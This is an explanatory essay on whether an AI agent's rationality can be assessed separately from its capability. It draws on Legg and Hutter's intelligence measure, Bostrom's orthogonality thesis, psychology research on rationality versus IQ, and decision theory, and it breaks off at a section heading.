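# Whether the Rationality of an AI Agent Can Be Assessed Separately from Its Capability

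## What it means to separate rationality from capability

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve a goal. It can fall short of that goal because it lacks an ability the task needs, or because it has the ability but uses it poorly. Psychologists, decision theorists and people who test AI systems have all asked, in different terms, whether poor use of an ability can be measured separately from the lack of it.

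Suppose two agents each check 100 invoices for errors and judge 70 of them correctly. Agent A went through the invoices twice, used all the time it had, and would still get 70 with another hour. Agent B went through them once and stopped, although a second pass would have brought it to 90. Their scores alone don't show how to improve them, since agent A needs better arithmetic while agent B only needs to keep checking.

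To tell the two agents apart, a tester could ask both for a second pass, raise the reward for each extra invoice, test the component skills one at a time, or look at the computation inside each program. Each method compares what the agent did with what it would have done under other conditions or with what its parts can do. Each can also mislead. For example, if the request for a second pass mentions where errors are easy to miss, the tester has helped the agent and can no longer tell what it could have done alone.

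Agents like B exist. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the models it tested could estimate a block's height fairly well from noisy measurements when that was the whole task. The same models did much worse when the estimate was one step in building a tower, often because they took too few measurements. In general, it is harder to tell whether a model that fails a benchmark lacks the capability or has a capability that the test did not correctly invoke, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists this among the field's open questions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also points out that an agent that fails consistently may look as if it is not pursuing the goal when it is actually unable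 to reach it.

### Agents, policies and scores

A few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, make the example precise. An agent's policy is the rule, possibly random, that it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. A reward is a number rating how good a result is, and the return is the total reward the agent collects on a task. If each correct invoice earns one point, agents A and B both have a return of 70. Their policies still differ, because a policy also covers situations that did not arise that day, such as a request to go through the pile again.

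Most of the agents now in question run on large language models, which are neural networks that produce text piece by piece. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a language model agent as such a model combined with "scaffolding", which includes tools such as a memory and a web browser, and the code that lets the model use them to plan and act over many steps. Gradient training sets the model's weights, which are the numerical strengths of the connections in the network. It calculates how a small change in each weight would affect a measure of success, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that improves that measure.

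### Capability and the use of it

Capability here means the most an agent can achieve on a task when it makes full use of its knowledge, skills and computation. Agent A's capability is 70 and agent B's is 90.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) give a more careful account, on which a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Their example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may get a vase wrong in a badly lit room without having lost that ability. A correct answer doesn't always show a capability, either. A model told to answer 57 to every question will give the right sum of 23 and 34 without doing any addition. To exclude such cases, Harding and Sharadin propose that a model counts as trying to add if its answer changes when the numbers change but not when the question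 is merely reworded.

Agent B would pass that test, since its verdicts do follow what is on the invoices. "Trying" in this thin sense is close to all or nothing, so half-hearted work still counts. Agent B has a capability of 90 on Harding and Sharadin's account because of a different clause, which requires reliable success under some set of background conditions, not every set. For a language model, the prompt is one of those conditions, so it would be enough for agent B to score 90 reliably when prompted to make a second pass.

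It also matters what counts as part of the agent and what counts as its conditions. Harding and Sharadin treat the bare network as the model and the software around it as conditions, though they allow that very elaborate scaffolding makes a new model. People who test agents usually want to know about the network and its software together. If the agent includes both, a network with a calculator and the same network without one are different agents, each with its own ceiling.

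*Epistemic rationality* is forming beliefs that fit the evidence, and *instrumental rationality* is choosing means that serve one's goals well, given what one believes and is able to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes the core of instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Jonathan Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for them to stop buying cigarettes and spend less time with smokers, and irrational to do nothing. The standard concerns how well the means fit the end, not the end itself. Way adds that if the means to an end would be wicked or crazy, one ought not to take them.

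Results are a poor guide to rationality when luck plays a part. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a game in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth round any sensible player has learned to say yes, but in that round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A player who never noticed the pattern may say no and survive, even though yes was the more intelligent answer given what the player knew.

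An agent's action depends on four things: its goal, its beliefs, its capability, and how it uses that capability. Any of these could explain why agent B stopped early. Its goal may have been to save computing time as well as to find errors, in which case stopping at 70 may have been the right choice, depending on how much time a second pass would have taken. Bounded optimality, which means running the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment, takes that time into account. Agent B may instead have believed that one pass had caught everything. It made no error of reasoning if its evidence supported that belief, but it made an epistemic error if it ignored a record of its own frequent mistakes. It may also have been unable to keep its place in the pile on a second pass without help, in which case its highest possible score working alone was below 90. Agent B failed purely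 in how it used its capability only if it wanted the highest score, had good reason to think a second pass would help, could have made one, and stopped anyway.

Of the four, the goal is the easiest for an outside observer to get wrong. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023), a survey of the field, argues that language models can look irrational because researchers judge them by measures that differ from the goals of their training. A model trained to continue human text may be doing well by that standard when it repeats a common human mistake in reasoning. Anyone who calls it irrational is assuming some other goal, such as giving true answers, and should say what that goal is.

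Whether use should be listed separately from capability depends on what one counts as a capability. Knowing when to check one's work is a skill that people learn, and agent B apparently lacks it, so B could be described as less capable than it seems, with no mention of rationality. But if every difference in use counts as a difference in some higher skill, then each agent always performs at its ceiling and there is nothing left to separate. The decision about what to count need not be arbitrary. Agent B can make a second pass and does so when asked, so it has the skill but does not use it unprompted. Psychologists call the corresponding tendency in people to check a first answer a thinking disposition, and distinguish it from the ability to check. Once a tester has fixed a list of abilities, they can ask how near an agent comes to the best that those abilities allow. An agent can reach that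 best and still do badly. Everitt and colleagues, who define goal-directedness as the extent to which an agent uses its capabilities towards a given goal, note that an agent with poor measuring skills will not build the best tower even when it does its best.

### Definitions that give one number

Much AI research does not separate rationality from capability. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found no unified definition of a rational agent in the field. According to *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018), AI researchers who lack a precise definition of intelligence often use rationality in its place, and by rationality they commonly mean maximising utility, a numerical measure of how good an outcome is. Some definitions do allow a distinction. In *What Is an Intelligent System?*, Molina (2026) describes an agent as acting rationally when its decisions aim at the greatest success, given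 its information and the limits on its resources, and a weak agent could meet that description. But the distinction is lost in measurement, because the usual practice, according to Molina, is to judge intelligence by observed behaviour on benchmarks.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom comes close to treating intelligence and rationality as synonyms in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). By intelligence he means "something like instrumental rationality", which he describes as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He wanted to separate intelligence from an agent's final goals. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Bostrom therefore isolates one of the four things behind an action, the goal, and leaves the other three largely together. His account has no obvious place for a skilled planner who does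 not bother to plan. He does allow, in a parenthesis, that an agent could be superintelligent without full instrumental rationality in every domain, which suggests that he did not think intelligence and rationality were strictly the same.

Legg and Hutter give the bundle a formula. Their informal definition is that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and the formal version is

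Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, described entirely by its policy: for each possible history of observations, rewards and actions, the probability of each next action.
- μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The goal is implicit in it, since the environment determines what earns reward.
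- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the expected return of the agent in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit, and simple environments count for most.

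The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reads the formula as a scalar measure of performance in decision making. It welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. In practice, testers can only approximate Υ because no program can compute K exactly.

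Neither problem affects whether the measure separates ability from use, because it would fail to do so under any set of weights. Suppose the invoice task is an environment with a complexity of 10 bits, which gives it a weight of 1/1024, and its return is scaled so that 100 correct invoices earn 1. The task then adds 0.7/1024, or about 0.00068, to each agent's total. The 0.9 that agent B could have reached does not appear in this term. It may appear in another, because E also contains environments in which the same task comes with an instruction to go through the pile twice, and there agent B will do better than agent A. But B's higher return there is added to its total just like a higher return from any other source. The pattern of returns across environments could distinguish the two agents, but the sum does not preserve it.

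One of Legg and Hutter's examples can be extended to show the same thing with two agents whose code differs. An agent at the foot of a playground slide can rest there for a small immediate reward, or climb for no reward and then earn a larger one by sliding down. Over two turns, climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting twice, but an agent that looks only at the next reward will never climb. A second agent's code includes a routine for looking two steps ahead, but the agent never calls it and otherwise acts like the first. The two agents have the same policy in every environment and therefore the same Υ.

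Legg and Hutter acknowledge that an agent might have no wish to apply its intelligence, but they set the case aside because that intelligence would be "unobservable and, more importantly, of no practical consequence". This is reasonable for an agent that never calls its routine under any circumstances, and one may doubt whether such an agent has the ability at all. But agent B's ability is observable and has practical consequences, because a one-line request brings out the missing 20 invoices. Legg and Hutter come close to conceding the point elsewhere in the same paper, where they say that the agent with the lowest intelligence is one that acts at random, at least among agents "not actively trying to perform badly". They need the exception because an agent can score below chance only by exploiting some regularity in the task. An agent that gets every answer wrong on a long true-or-false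 test almost certainly knows the answers, yet the formula would rank it below an agent that tosses a coin.

### Distinct concepts and independent quantities

"Are rationality and capability separate?" can mean two things, and evidence for an answer to one is often no evidence about the other.

The conceptual question is whether rationality and capability are different properties, and one coherent case is enough to show that they are. If agents A and B are possible as described, with the same goal and equally good beliefs, then how much an agent can do and how well it uses what it can do are different facts about it. The objection that good use is only another skill disputes this distinction, and one can evaluate it without testing any machine.

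The statistical question is whether the two vary independently in real agents, which a thought experiment can't answer. Reading and arithmetic are different skills, but children who are good at one tend to be good at the other, partly because the same schooling improves both. Rationality and capability might be related in the same way. If the training that makes a model more able also makes it better at using its abilities, then agents like B will be rare among strong models, and a separate test of rationality will add little to a ranking by capability. If the two often differ in level, a capability score will be a bad guide to what an agent does unprompted.

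Bostrom draws the same distinction for the orthogonality thesis. He says in a footnote that the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goal are logically possible, and that a possible combination may still be hard to build. He also mentions constraints that hold even in principle. For instance, a very unintelligent system might not have the memory for very complex goals. A similar constraint probably applies to rationality and capability. Comparing options and checking answers take computation, so an agent with very little ability may have few ways of using it well or badly.

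The answer to the statistical question depends on which agents and tasks are studied. A correlation among this year's language models, most of which were trained in similar ways, may not hold for agents built differently. A useful correlation also requires separate measures of rationality and capability. If a researcher scores capability by success on one set of tasks and rationality by success on another, the two scores may rise together simply because both partly measure ability.

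## How psychology separates rational thinking from intelligence

Psychologists have spent several decades building separate measures of intelligence and rationality in people. They measure rationality mostly with bias tasks, short problems with a tempting answer that breaks a rule of logic, probability or sound decision making. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised many of these tasks, beginning in the 1970s. Intelligence tests contain few such tasks. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, argue that the tests therefore leave out an important part of good thinking, and propose a test that would give people a rationality quotient, or RQ, alongside their IQ.

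Intelligence tests also measure people at their best. Someone who takes one knows that every item deserves effort, but in daily life nobody points out which problems need a second look. Best and usual performance can differ considerably even in simple work. In a 1988 study of supermarket cashiers, Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli found that a cashier's top speed at processing items correlated only weakly with their usual speed.

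### Stanovich's three-part model

Keith Stanovich, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, divides thinking into three kinds of process, which he calls minds. The *autonomous mind* consists of fast, automatic processes that produce a first answer with little effort. The *reflective mind* consists of the person's goals, beliefs and thinking dispositions, which determine whether the person accepts the first answer or stops to override it. The *algorithmic mind* carries out the override. It holds back the first answer while the person works out a better one, which takes working memory and control of attention. Intelligence tests mainly measure the algorithmic mind.

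The best-known bias task shows how the parts work together. A bat costs a dollar more than a ball, and the two together cost $1.10. What is the price of the ball? For most people, the autonomous mind immediately supplies "10 cents". A person who stops to check will see that the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. To find the right answer, let b be the price of the ball. Then b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2b = 0.10 and the ball costs 5 cents.

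Several failures can lead to the answer "10 cents". Some people never doubt it, or don't follow up a doubt. These are failures of the reflective mind, since checking the answer takes one addition that nearly every adult can do. Others start to check but lose track of one price while working out the other, which is a failure of the algorithmic mind. Some don't know how to turn "a dollar more" into an equation. Psychologists call this kind of knowledge *mindware*, and a person without it can stop and concentrate but still fail to solve the problem. The wrong answer alone doesn't show which failure occurred. Stanovich and West note that many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard answered 10 cents, and it is hard to believe that they couldn't have done the sum.

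A right answer is also ambiguous evidence of reflection. Valerie Thompson and colleagues found in 2018 that people who scored higher on intelligence tests more often gave the correct answer before deliberating. One reading of this result is that practice had made the correct method automatic for them, so they would get full marks for reflection without having reflected.

Another of Stanovich and West's examples depends more on mindware. Suppose a virus infects 1 person in 1,000, and a test detects every infection but also comes out positive for 5% of healthy people. A randomly chosen person tests positive. When asked how likely this person is to have the virus, people most often answer 95%. But among 1,000 people, about one will be infected and about 50 healthy people will test positive, so the chance is about 1 in 51, or 2%. Someone who has never learned to take account of the base rate,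 which is how common the virus is in the population, may think hard and still answer 95%.

Stanovich and West count this as a failure of rationality. They divide rationality into a fluid part, made up of thinking dispositions, and a crystallised part, made up of knowledge that helps or hinders good reasoning. They later developed the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, which has 20 subtests and covers both parts. In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023) therefore describe rationality as broader than intelligence, with cognitive ability as one of its components.

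That division differs from the one between having a capability and using it. A person who doesn't know about base rates lacks a capability, however willing they are to reflect. An RQ therefore mixes ability, knowledge and use, and Stanovich's definition of rationality makes some correlation between RQ and IQ inevitable. Within his model, the thinking dispositions of the reflective mind come closest to use alone. The rationality test includes questionnaires on these dispositions only as supplements, because a higher score isn't always better (a person who keeps gathering evidence, for example, may never decide).

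### Baron's rival view

Jonathan Baron, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, accepted in the 1980s that capacities and dispositions differ but counted both as parts of intelligence. He defined intelligence as the set of mental properties that make a person effective at reaching their goals across many environments. Someone with a quick mind and a large memory who always settles for the first idea has only some of these properties. Baron also thought that teaching can change dispositions in a way that it cannot change capacities such as mental speed, which gave him a practical reason to distinguish the two.

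Much of the disagreement between Stanovich and Baron is over the meaning of "intelligence". Stanovich uses the word for what standard tests measure, while Baron uses it for everything that makes thinking effective. Both would agree that someone may be able to check an answer without being inclined to. But if intelligence includes such dispositions, conventional ability tests measure only part of it, and their overlap with rationality tests is limited evidence of how intelligence and rationality relate.

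Researchers have tested whether thinking dispositions predict anything that cognitive ability does not. One such disposition is what Baron called *actively open-minded thinking*, the tendency to look for evidence against one's own view and to consider alternatives before reaching a conclusion. Stanovich and Toplak measure it with a questionnaire on, for instance, whether people should take into account evidence that goes against their beliefs. Scores on the questionnaire predict performance on many bias tasks, often even after researchers control for cognitive ability. But the added prediction can be small. In a 2008 study by West and colleagues, a composite of thinking dispositions explained a further 3% of the variation in rationality scores after the researchers controlled for scores on the SAT, the American college admission test.

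Questionnaires have their own faults. When researchers replaced the word "belief" with "opinion" in the items, the correlation between open-mindedness and religious belief shrank from −.42 to −.20, probably because religious respondents had taken "belief" to mean their faith. The questionnaire also does not predict who avoids *myside bias*, the habit of judging evidence in favour of one's own opinion, even though its items are about fairness to opposing evidence. People may be describing how they would like to think rather than how they actually think.

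### Four explanations for a wrong answer

A person can give a wrong answer on a bias task without being irrational. In experiments with university students in the late 1990s, Stanovich and his colleague Richard West tested four other explanations for wrong answers. The person may have made a passing slip, which psychologists call a performance error. The task may exceed the person's computational limits. The experimenter may have applied the wrong norm, so that the supposedly wrong answer is right. Or the person may have understood the task differently from the experimenter and answered sensibly on that understanding.

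Slips are random, so a slip on one task should not predict a slip on another. But in two studies, students who did badly on one bias task tended to do badly on others, with correlations of about .25 to .40 between several of the tasks. The two psychologists therefore concluded that random slips play only a minor part in these errors.

If computational limits cause reasoning errors, students with more ability should make fewer of them. The researchers measured ability with SAT scores and found moderate correlations between the scores and performance.

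| Task | First experiment (about 180 students) | Second experiment (about 530 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether an argument is valid when its conclusion is hard to believe, or the reverse | .47 | .41 |
| Choosing which cards to turn over to test a rule | .39 | not used |
| Preferring survey data to one vivid story | .35 | .38 |
| Judging an argument apart from one's own opinion | .36 | .37 |
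| Seeing whether two things vary together | not used | .24 |
| Changing several factors at once when testing a hypothesis | not used | −.22 |
| Judging a decision by how it happened to turn out | not used | −.17 |
| Judging a bad outcome more harshly because a good one is easy to imagine | not used | −.21 |
| All seven tasks of the second experiment combined | | .55 |

The correlations are negative for tasks on which a high score means more bias, so students with higher SAT scores tended to do better on every task. The largest correlation for a single task was .47, which means that SAT scores accounted for only about 22% of the variation. On each task, some students of modest ability gave the correct answer, which suggests that most of the students who failed it could have solved it. Two other biases, overconfidence in one's knowledge and the tendency to overestimate how many people share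 one's opinions, had almost no relation to ability. All these students had got into university, so their range of ability was narrow, which makes the correlations smaller than they would be in the whole population.

To test whether a norm was wrong, the two used a principle from Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky: the better people understand a problem, the more likely they should be to accept the norm that really applies to it. If able students reject the official answer more often than the rest, that is a reason to doubt it. This happened with a disease-testing problem almost identical to the virus example. Students who put the chance of disease above 90% had higher ability scores than those who put it below 10%, where the official answer lies. Few students changed their minds after reading an argument for the official answer.

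So Stanovich and West's data cast doubt on the kind of problem they later used to illustrate irrationality. The arithmetic in the virus example is correct, and it is more likely that the able students misunderstood something than that 95% is right. The students who gave a low figure paid less attention to statistics in other problems, so some of them may have reached it without a sound calculation. Still, the result shows the danger of using ability to decide what counts as rational. If researchers keep only the norms that able people follow, rationality and intelligence will correlate regardless of how they are actually related.

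People may read a question differently than the experimenter intended, as in Kahneman and Tversky's problem about Linda, whose description suggests a feminist activist. Most people judge it more probable that Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But a person who takes "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist" has made no mistake in probability. Unlike a slip, such a misreading would recur if the person took the test again. Stanovich and West accepted that an answer can be judged only under some reading of the question, but held that some readings are more reasonable than others. Otherwise, someone could excuse any error by inventing a reading that made the answer correct.

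The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen had argued in 1981 that experiments of this kind could not, even in principle, show that human reasoning is irrational. He took from linguistics the distinction between competence, meaning the rules a person has mastered, and performance, meaning what they do on a given occasion. A tired speaker may garble a sentence without having lost the grammar of the language. Cohen held that we work out which rules of reasoning are correct by collecting ordinary people's considered intuitions about particular inferences and fitting them into a consistent system. A theory of people's reasoning competence has to fit those same intuitions, so he concluded that competence can't fall short of the norm. When someone errs, either something interfered with their performance, or they lacked some special training, or the experimenter applied the wrong norm.

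The correlations between bias tasks are evidence against random slips as the explanation, but they don't refute all of Cohen's view, because he sometimes counted lasting limits on memory and computation as performance errors too. His account of where norms come from is easier to dispute. Few students changed their answer to the disease-testing problem after reading an argument for the official answer, even though the arithmetic supports the official answer. So people can keep a wrong intuition even after some reflection. Stanovich and West also pointed out that defenders of human rationality question a norm only when most people violate it.

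If Cohen were right, every normal adult would have the competence to reason well, and the differences between adults would lie in performance. How well people use their capability could therefore still be measured separately from the capability itself. His argument also does not extend to artificial agents, because it depends on the reasoners being the people whose intuitions supply the norms.

### Partial correlation

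To find out whether a rationality test adds anything to an intelligence test, researchers often use a partial correlation, which measures how two things relate once one has removed what a third thing predicts about each. Suppose rationality and intelligence correlate at 0.5, rationality and some life outcome, such as staying out of debt, at 0.4, and intelligence and the outcome at 0.5. Because rational people in this example also tend to be intelligent, part of the 0.4 may come from intelligence. The route through intelligence contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which leaves 0.15. One then rescales this for the variation that remains in rationality and in the outcome after removing intelligence:

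(0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.5²) × (1 − 0.5²)) = 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20.

Among people with the same intelligence score, then, the more rational would still tend to do somewhat better. Squaring 0.20 gives 0.04, so rationality accounts for 4% of the variation in the outcome that intelligence doesn't explain. Real data show effects of this kind. In 2007, Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues reported that people who scored low on a set of decision tasks had more bad outcomes in life, even after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through new problems.

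The result depends heavily on how well each test measures what it should. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in a test's scores that does not come from random error. If the intelligence test in the example has a reliability of 0.8, both of its correlations are too low and should be 0.56 instead of 0.5. Correcting them lowers the partial correlation from 0.20 to 0.13, because the imperfect test had removed too little of the effect of intelligence and so made rationality look more independent than it is. If instead the intelligence test is perfect and the rationality test has a reliability of 0.5, the corrected partial correlation rises to 0.35, because random error in the rationality test had hidden some of rationality's contribution.

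A partial correlation also attributes to intelligence everything the two tests share. If careful people earn higher IQ scores because they check their answers, controlling for IQ removes some of the effect of their carefulness. Baron would count that part as intelligence anyway, but anyone trying to isolate good use would get an estimate that is too low.

### How far the two overlap

In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021) dealt with noisy tests by estimating latent variables. A latent variable is what several tests have in common, so it is largely free of the random errors in each test. They tested 331 people aged 18 to 35 from the Georgia Institute of Technology and the city of Atlanta, about half of whom had attended college. Ten tasks measured fluid intelligence, working memory and attention control. Four bias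 tasks measured rationality: the card-selection problem, a set of problems like the Linda problem, and two kinds of base-rate problem.

The latent variables for general intelligence and rationality correlated at .54, so they shared 29% of their variance. A model that fixed the correlation at 1 fitted the data significantly worse. The researchers also fitted a model with a general factor behind all the tasks and a rationality factor behind the bias tasks alone. Each bias task in this model was more strongly related to the rationality factor than to the general factor. For problems like Linda's, the loadings were .73 on the rationality factor and .45 on the general factor.

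It is less clear what that extra factor measures. Burgoyne and colleagues did not test thinking dispositions, and they acknowledge that the bias tasks may share a format or a reliance on knowledge of probability. Their results for attention control also complicate Stanovich's division. Attention control is the ability to suppress an automatic response, such as a glance towards a flashing light. It explained the whole link between working memory and rationality, and accounting for it reduced the correlation between fluid intelligence and rationality from .56 to .32. Some people who fail to override a first answer may therefore lack the ability to do so, not just the inclination.

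*Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger study, of 4,407 people, that separates rational thinking from intelligence more directly. It was designed jointly by researchers who had disagreed in print about the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems like the bat and ball. Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel had argued that it was just a maths test, while Shane Frederick, who devised it, believed that it also measured whether people stop to think. Everyone took an eight-item reflection test and eight ordinary maths problems of similar difficulty. In one reflection item, about a drill and a hammer, 67% gave the tempting wrong answer and 26% the correct one.

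Scores on the maths problems and the reflection test correlated at .75, or .88 after correction for unreliability, but two factors still described the scores better than one. The maths problems better predicted skill with numbers, while the reflection test better predicted several other things, including answers to trick questions that involve little or no mathematics.

The researchers then told people which items they had got wrong and let them try again. The average score on the reflection test rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of 8, so people corrected an average of 1.2 of their 5.3 errors, a little under a quarter. Each item asks for a number, so knowing that one answer is wrong does not reveal the right one. People were therefore able to fix at least that share of their errors once they knew about them. The remaining errors are harder to classify, because some people may not have cared to try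 again.

Scores after the second chance behaved more like those on a maths test. Meyer and colleagues used both sets of scores together to predict performance on the non-mathematical trick questions, and the first attempt had a weight of .48, compared with .08 for the second-chance score. When they predicted skill with numbers, the weights were .11 and .55. The first attempt thus contained information about whether people check their answers unprompted, and most of that information disappeared once the researchers had pointed out their errors.

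The strongest evidence that rationality and intelligence overlap comes from a twin study that Timothy Bates, a psychologist at the University of Edinburgh, published in the journal *Intelligence*. *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Bates used data on 1,570 identical and fraternal twins from the Brisbane Adolescent Twin Study. The twins had taken the Cognitive Reflection Test and tests of vocabulary, numerical reasoning, and patterns in letters and numbers. Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so if identical twins are more alike on a trait, that trait is probably partly genetic. Bates found that both rationality and intelligence were strongly heritable.

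RiotIQ's *Cognitive rationality is heritable and lies under general cognitive ability*, a summary on a test maker's forum, describes three models that Bates compared. In the first, rationality was separate from intelligence. In the second, the two overlapped but rationality remained partly distinct, and in the third, rationality fell wholly under general intelligence. The third model fitted best, and Bates told Dolan that irrationality is "one of the best IQ tests available". In the forum thread *Study suggests that "rationality" can be used to measure one's cognitive ability*, a reader of the paper's diagram gives the correlation between the reflection test and the general factor as .70. If that is right, general intelligence explains 49% of the variation in reflection scores.

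The other 51% includes random error, which is considerable in a test of only a few items. It may also include something specific to reflection, but this is hard to separate from error with a single test of rationality. Twin data help separate the two, because random error does not make identical twins more alike, and Bates still found no need for an additional factor. His result is good evidence that the Cognitive Reflection Test measures mostly general ability, and the correlation of .88 with maths problems in Meyer and colleagues' study supports the same conclusion. Bates's result is much weaker evidence about rationality in general, because he tested none of the biases that have little relation to ability.

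Shared genes would not make rational thinking and intelligence identical. *Heritability of preferred thinking styles and a genetic link to working memory*, a separate twin study, looked at people's preference for rational thinking instead of their test scores. It attributed 34% of the variation in this preference to genes and the rest to experiences that twins do not share, although its simpler analyses gave ambiguous results. It also found that genes accounted for 60% of the link between the preference and working memory. The inclination to think things through may therefore share some of its origins with the ability to do so and still depend a good deal on experience.

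The correlation between rational thinking and intelligence varies with the tests used. Stanovich and West report that it is usually .20 to .35 for single tasks in probabilistic or scientific reasoning, and that myside bias is almost independent of intelligence among university students. Their full rationality test correlated at .695 with a short test of verbal ability. Adding up its 20 subtests removes much of the noise in each, and the total also includes a good deal of knowledge that able people are more likely to have acquired.

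The relation between bias and intelligence also depends on how a tester presents the task. Several biases have little relation to intelligence when each person sees only one version of a problem, for example a medical treatment described either by its survival rate or by its death rate. Someone who sees both versions may realise that the answers ought to agree, and able people are probably better at acting on that hint. People who see only one version have to notice without a hint that the description could bias their answer.

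### Unreliable tests and the search for one rationality factor

Bias tasks are noisier than intelligence tests, so the observed correlation between the two understates how closely the underlying skills are related. In Burgoyne and colleagues' study, the four bias tasks had reliabilities of .44, .46, .66 and .69, against .72 to .91 for the ability tasks. One of the base-rate tasks, with a reliability of .46, correlated at .33 with Raven's matrices, a standard test of pattern reasoning with a reliability of .81. Two tests with those reliabilities can't be expected to correlate at more than √(.46 × .81) = .61, even if they measure exactly the same thing. Dividing .33 by .61 gives an estimated true correlation of .54.

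The card-selection problems were also too hard. People solved an average of 0.74 out of 10, so most scores were near zero and could hardly correlate with anything. Some of the answer keys are also questionable. One base-rate item describes Kurt, who works long hours on Wall Street and wears Armani suits, and asks whether he is more likely to live in a condo or a farmhouse, given that farmhouses outnumber condos in the sample by about 332 to 1. If the description fits a condo owner 300 times better than a farmhouse owner, the two answers are almost equally likely, and a reasonable person could choose the one marked wrong.

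A quotient for rationality makes sense only if people who are rational in one respect tend to be rational in others. The evidence for such a general factor is mixed. On one of Burgoyne and colleagues' base-rate tasks, which asked for probabilities as in the virus example, people who did better on the ability tests and the other bias tasks tended to give answers further from the correct one. The researchers suggest that the wording of some items may have confused people. They dropped this task from their latent rationality variable because including it would have made scores on that variable hard to interpret. This was reasonable, but it also made the remaining factor more coherent.

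Even then, the rationality factor explained 74% of the variation on the problems like Linda's, 33% on the remaining base-rate task and only 11% on card selection. Burgoyne and colleagues think the factor mainly reflects probabilistic reasoning. Other researchers analysing sets of bias tasks have often needed more than one factor, and Stanovich and West expect rationality to consist of many different dispositions and pieces of knowledge. In that case, an RQ wouldn't measure a single trait, but it would be useful in the way a total school mark is.

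### What the method needs

These studies all infer a difference between rationality and intelligence from how scores vary across people, so they need many comparable people. A partial correlation of 0.20 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.30 with 331 people, but about −0.28 to 0.60 with 20, so in the smaller sample the true relation could be absent, negative or strong. A correlation between rationality and capability across 20 AI models would be just as uncertain, and more so if several of the models were near copies from one developer. The method also fails when everyone in a sample is equally prone to an error, because the scores don't vary and correlations can't reveal the error or show whether these people could have avoided it.

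The tests have to be reliable and suitably difficult, with several different tasks for each property. Longer tests reduce random error, but they do not help if a test meant to measure rationality also requires mathematics. Giving people a second chance, as Meyer and colleagues did, is more informative about that problem than adding a hundred items, because it compares each person's first attempt with what they can do after a warning.

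Finally, the people in the sample must share a norm, meaning that the same answer is right for all of them. Psychologists can usually assume that adults who speak the same language interpret a question similarly and want to answer it correctly, though the cases of Linda and Kurt show that this assumption can fail even then. The assumption is riskier for artificial agents whose developers trained them for different purposes.

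## Judging a choice by what the agent could have computed

The psychologists' method needs many people, but decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its goals and beliefs, can in principle separate rationality from capability in a single agent. A decision theorist describes the agent's beliefs, its options and the limits on what it can compute, then works out the best choice under those conditions and compares it with the choice the agent made.

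### Expected utility

Most decision theorists define the best choice as the one with the highest expected utility. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o), summed over every outcome o.

Here p(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, and u(o) is the utility of that outcome.

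*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) uses the example of a machine that sorts letters by postcode. Suppose a correctly sorted letter is worth 1, a letter in the wrong bin is worth −2, and a letter rejected for hand sorting is worth 0. The machine reads a smudged postcode and assigns a probability of 0.6 to the letter belonging in bin 7. Sending it there has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2, so the machine should reject it.

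If the letter does belong in bin 7, the best choice given the facts was to send it there, but the best choice given the machine's beliefs was still to reject it. Philosophers call the first kind of choice *objectively* rational and the second *subjectively* rational. Russell and Subramanian take the expectation over the agent's beliefs, so on their account even a perfectly rational agent need not know everything.

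Objective rationality can also be judged by the true probabilities instead of the actual outcome. Suppose 95% of postcodes with this kind of smudge belong in bin 7. The true expected utility of sending such a letter there is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, so a machine that keeps rejecting these letters loses a lot of utility over a year. Its choices follow correctly from its beliefs, so any failure of rationality is epistemic.

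### Russell's four standards

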